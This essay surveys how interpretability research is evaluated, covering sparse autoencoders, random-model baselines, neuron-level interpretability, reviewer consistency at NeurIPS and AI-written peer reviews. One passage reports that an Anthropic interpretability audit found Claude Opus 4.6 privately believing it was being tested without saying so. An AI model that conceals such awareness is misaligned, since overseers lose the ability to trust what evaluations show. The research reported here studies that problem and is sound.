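Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had randomised the language model instead of the SAE. The usual scores were often too similar to show which model had been trained. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a famous brain-imaging study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against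 explicit alternatives.

The salmon comparison is a little unfair to SAEs. A dead salmon has no thoughts to find, but a random language model still carries information about the words it receives, so a feature that fires on the word "bridge" could correctly describe a random model. Yona and Greenfeld had raised the same problem with saliency maps. High scores on random models do show, however, that the scores can't be evidence of anything the model learned in training.

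Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs in general. Others have tried to work out when SAEs should succeed. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, each SAE design can find only concepts arranged in a way that suits it. ReLU SAEs need concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK SAEs need concepts that point at different angles. In their ICLR paper *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose a reweighted SAE and report that its features are more interpretable. Such changes may well help, but a better interpretability score is weaker evidence than it was before the random baselines were reported.

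### Research that skips the reviewers

Much of the influential work on SAEs never went through conference review. Anthropic publishes both long reports and short notes on its own site. In one set of notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper.

A recent example of the longer kind is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two language models instead of a list of features. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

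The descriptions also lack ground truth, and the researchers acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful. The two models could converge on wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability methods. They also released code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can test the method but not the findings about Claude.

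When a report has no assigned reviewers, checking it depends on who takes an interest. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its 2023 report, and Neel Nanda went further by repeating the work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable, and concluded that the core results "seem to replicate". Nanda also released the code and two trained SAEs. Conference reviewers rarely do this much. But the replication relied on the same kind of evidence as the original, so it showed that other people could get interpretable features too, without showing that these were the right features.

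Laboratories also check one another's work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) replicated and extended Anthropic's method for tracing circuits through learned features. Most conference papers get less scrutiny than this, although the group included some of the method's developers.

None of these checks can stop a weak claim from appearing, and authors don't have to answer their critics. Potts also worries that work from a famous laboratory gets attention whatever its quality, while everyone else has to earn it by doing well on a benchmark. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued instead that a young field needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Potts has some sympathy for this view but notes that AxBench took a few months and very little money to build, so a large company could easily produce a new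 benchmark every week.

### Back to neurons

In autumn 2026, two companies published work that challenges the original reason for using SAEs, which was that individual neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire put online in October, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The classic example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this mostly on the model's architecture and on weak tools, and reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of those neurons become easily interpretable.

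Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view of language models. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which published it on its alignment blog on 23 November. Earlier studies had mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the gospel author John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The neuron's automatic label, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention John.

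They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, which gives better evidence than a list of examples. Facts were harder to trace to particular neurons, because making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those represented related concepts.

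A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Methods with labelled examples also detected concepts best in AxBench.

Outsiders have started to check these claims. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that Goodfire published on 10 November, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. It includes comparisons with random directions, a precaution that the early SAE papers would have benefited from. But its sparsity figures come from one model. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the tested parts of that model raised its loss by just 2.9%.

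Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported the same measurement on 23 open models. To stay within the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each word or part of a word, and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, which favours Goodfire's view. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, and anyone trying to follow its computation would have to read all the neurons it needs.

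## Whether reviewing changed how interpretability is evaluated

A few dozen review threads can show what particular reviewers wanted, but not whether the field's habits changed. To study that, researchers have surveyed how hundreds of published papers evaluate their explanations. Papers that offered only examples became less common at the main conferences in the late 2010s, but it is much harder to tell whether reviewers contributed to this.

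### One new method in three had only examples

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explain" and "interpret". After reading the matches, they kept 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Some 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study, with some papers doing both. Only about 5% tested the method on experts in the relevant field.

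Nauta and colleagues counted about 100 methods that reviewers at selective conferences accepted on examples alone. Lipton had complained about this in 2017 without giving a count, and his complaint applied to a sizeable minority of papers. The true number may be a little lower, because Nauta and colleagues didn't read appendices, where authors often put extra tests.

They also charted the results by year, starting in 2016 because they had only eight papers from before then. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, and user studies stayed at around 20%. They concluded that evaluation practice was maturing.

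Many of the new quantitative evaluations measured plausibility, as did the localisation scores that one of Dabkowski and Gal's reviewers had criticised. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, usually called faithfulness in this field, and coherence, which is close to plausibility. Among the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured exactly one property, often coherence. They list 62 papers that compared explanations with what people who know the subject would expect, and five that randomised the model's weights. The comparison is a little unfair because the randomisation test was new in 2018.

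### Three counts of tests with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting a human study, and 128 of those (0.7% of all 18,254) reported one.

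The headline figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". It didn't include "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers, found a share about thirty times the headline figure, though they looked only at new methods from leading conferences.

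Of the 128 studies, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the newest count in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to settle basic definitions before inventing more methods. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 17% proposed a new metric and 11% included a user study.

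| | Papers | Period | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | About a decade | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | 2023–2025 | 11% |

The first and last rows cover different conferences, so they don't show that user studies became half as common after 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), and found user studies in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers. The earlier sample included both conferences, which may explain much of the gap.

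Their data also show no clear recent trend towards testing faithfulness. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of papers claiming to do so rose from 49% to 52% at NeurIPS and fell from 58% to 53% at ICML. At ICLR, it fell from 63% to 61% between 2024 and 2025. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. They also asked the model what each paper claimed to do, not whether the test was any good.

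### The case against the field's habits

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued that researchers rely too much on intuition. They mainly objected that interpretability papers rarely state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, "the network looks at the bird's beak" is vague enough to fit almost any result, whereas an experiment could refute "covering the beak lowers the network's score more than covering an equal area elsewhere".

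They also warned of the "seductive allure of visualization", because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate. There are too many models and inputs to check by looking at pictures, and relying on pictures lets researchers pick the examples that suit them, perhaps without noticing.

One of their case studies was saliency maps. They pointed out that gradient-based maps emphasise edges, which also catch people's eyes, so the maps gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. They cited two experiments in which people tried to predict what a network would do. Saliency maps didn't improve the predictions in one and helped only weakly in the other.

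Morcos and Leavitt considered intuition essential for finding good questions, but they objected to relying on it alone. They criticised researchers' habits and did not discuss reviewers. However, the count by Nauta and colleagues shows that reviewers at major conferences accepted many papers that did so.

Casper made similar complaints in 2023 and wanted the field to adopt the standards of engineering. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites Casper on cherry-picking, which means showing results only for favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. One of GANSpace's reviewers had a similar worry about how the paper found its sliders.

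A related problem with judging by intuition is that it treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. If the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron all show wheels, it is reasonable to guess that the neuron detects wheels. A researcher could test this by switching the neuron off and seeing whether the network gets worse at recognising cars and bicycles but not boats.

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that each account was partly right, and that the results could not be compared because the experiments differed.

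### In defence of looser standards

The usual reply is that a young field has to explore before it can know what good evidence looks like. Lan and colleagues agree that it was useful for mechanistic interpretability to start without fixed rules, but they think researchers have now learned enough to begin writing some down. They want the rules to be minimal and open to revision, partly because a paper that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is.

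Strict tests can also lead to good ideas being rejected. Nauta and colleagues cite an argument from research on human-computer interaction that testing a design with users too early can quash creative ideas or promote poor ones. Other researchers they cite object to user studies at any stage, because participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations to ones that describe the network accurately. Hertzmann makes a related objection to compulsory tables of numbers.

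Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a stronger version of the argument, based on the history of deep learning. That field found methods that worked long before anyone could explain why, so perhaps interpretability's problems will also resolve without special effort. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy on shared benchmarks kept rising. Interpretability has no such measure of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

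This is a good answer, and the lack of ground truth is a large part of the reason for it. But that doesn't mean reviewers should reject exploratory papers. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the sensible compromise of matching the type of evaluation to the claim. Examples are enough for a paper that only reports patterns, but not for one that claims to show how a network decides. By that rule, a reviewer who finds the evidence weak can ask for a weaker claim instead of another experiment, as happened with the GPT-2 circuit.

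Defenders can also point out that people find these methods useful. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. However, 44% of respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, so some may have been helped by explanations that were wrong. People who liked the methods may also have been more willing to answer.

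### Why the trend doesn't show that reviewers caused it

While papers with only anecdotal evidence were becoming rarer between 2016 and 2020, Adebayo and colleagues published the randomisation tests and Hooker and colleagues published ROAR. Nauta and colleagues found that papers evaluating or applying existing methods, without introducing a new one, became much more common in 2019 and again in 2020. An author writing in 2020 had existing tests to run and well-known failures to worry about, and might have added a metric even if no reviewer had asked for one.

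The subject matter changed as well. In the 2023–2025 sample, 31% of papers were about concepts, including those found by SAEs, and only 18% were about attribution. Training some kinds of model automatically produces a metric, such as an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose half of all saliency papers report a metric and nine in ten SAE papers do. If a field moves from only saliency papers to an even mix of the two, the share reporting a metric rises from 50% to 70% without researchers becoming more careful.

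Reviewers could also have had an effect that review threads don't show. Authors who expect a demand for numbers may add them before submitting. Reviewers can also change what gets published by rejecting more of one kind of paper, even if they persuade no one. If authors submit 100 papers with only examples and 100 with metrics, and reviewers accept 20 of the first group and 30 of the second, the share of papers with only examples is 50% among submissions but 40% among publications. Nauta and colleagues counted only published papers, so their data can't separate selection by reviewers from a change in what authors do.

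ICLR keeps both the submitted and the revised versions of papers, so someone could test reviewers' influence more directly by taking a few hundred interpretability papers and counting how many metrics authors added only after a reviewer asked for them. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It would still leave out metrics that authors add because they expect reviewers to ask.

### A number can satisfy a reviewer and measure little

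A metric that authors choose themselves is weak evidence, even if they compute it honestly. Suppose a new method is no better than its rival, and the authors compare the two on five independent metrics, with either method equally likely to win on each. The new method has about a 97% chance of winning on at least one. The authors could report only that metric and still meet a reviewer's request for quantitative evaluation.

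Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper about causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, object when researchers switch off part of a network and report the size of the resulting change in behaviour as proof of a particular mechanism. That number only describes what happened. It supports the mechanism only under further assumptions, for instance that switching off one part didn't activate another that is normally idle. In an audit of ten papers, they judged that five presented such a metric as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two, which kept them separate, were both about how these methods fail.

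Lin and Liu are right about assumptions, as the disputes over subspace patching illustrate. Their audit is much weaker, because they chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They also get some details wrong, such as describing the GPT-2 circuit as ten heads when it has 26. A second audit covered 30 papers and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, but the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find one.

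### The same paper before two committees

A review thread records the opinions of three or four people, and a different group might have objected to different things. NeurIPS has measured how much the choice of reviewers matters by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran this experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021.

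| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The two NeurIPS committees did better than chance in 2021, when each accepted only about 15% of the papers that the other had rejected. But about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run the process again. That share didn't rise as annual submissions grew more than fivefold.

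Some of the disagreement is harmless. The 2021 figure drops to 16.0% if one committee's borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with the other's rejection, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the area chairs about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

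In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. If, hypothetically, each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw, a committee of three will miss it 34% of the time, and exactly one of two such committees will find it 45% of the time. Only one of SHAP's three reviewers reported the error in Max SHAP, so another committee might easily have missed it.

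Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is the reviewer's own view of this paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was particular to the reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, which is slightly misleading, because a reviewer who overlooked a mistake would contribute to it as well as one with unusual taste.

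They also checked whether scores predicted citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers, but they did find one among the rejected papers they could trace to other venues. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. Citations are also a doubtful measure of whether a paper is right, since SHAP has tens of thousands despite its faulty theorem.

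Researchers may be able to measure this noise without duplicating papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 by simulating a second committee. With settings matched to the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the simulation reproduced that experiment's 23.0% disagreement.

None of these studies examines interpretability separately. Reviewers might well disagree more there, since they have no ground truth and no settled view of what counts as evidence, but nobody seems to have measured this. Reviewing could still affect the field even if decisions are noisy. If adding a metric raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 30%, no single author could tell, but 50 more of every 1,000 papers that added one would be accepted.

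### Busier conferences and AI-written reviews

Submissions have grown a lot, but the number of reviews per reviewer may not have. At NeurIPS in 2014, 1,474 reviewers produced around 6,000 scores, or about four each. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, also about four each. These are different conferences, and some reviewers had much heavier loads than the average. Still, the figures suggest that conferences coped with growth mainly by recruiting more reviewers, some of them through compulsory reviewing. In 2026, ICML required anyone with four or more submissions to review unless exempt.

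Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran it on every ICLR 2026 review. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Pangram also ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it misclassified no fully human review as fully AI-generated.

That check doesn't cover the hardest cases, which are reviews that a person drafted and a language model rewrote. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a rival detector and compares it with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers:

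| | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a person | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors classify most reviews as involving AI, but their estimates of how many were written entirely by AI differ almost fivefold. Nobody knows how these reviews were written, so the comparison can't show which detector is more accurate. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports that the share of ICLR reviews classified as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. Its detector made no errors on the 2021 reviews, but it was trained on those reviews.

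Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of some peer reviews because they were unusually wordy and requested non-standard statistical analyses, according to a *Nature* report summarised in Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. If AI-written reviews often include such requests, interpretability papers could gain metrics that no human reviewer thought necessary. Any increase in metrics after about 2023 would then be even harder to attribute to reviewers' judgement.

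In 2026, ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICML had one policy that banned them and another that allowed limited use, such as giving the paper to a model that keeps it confidential. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules they had agreed to. They were reviewing because of papers submitted to ICML, which rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. Searches found no comparable figures for NeurIPS.

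ICML's *LLM Policy* also describes assigning reviewers to the two policies partly at random, so that the organisers could compare outcomes. If the organisers examine the text of the reviews as well as the scores, the results could show whether reviewers allowed to use AI ask for different evidence from those who aren't.
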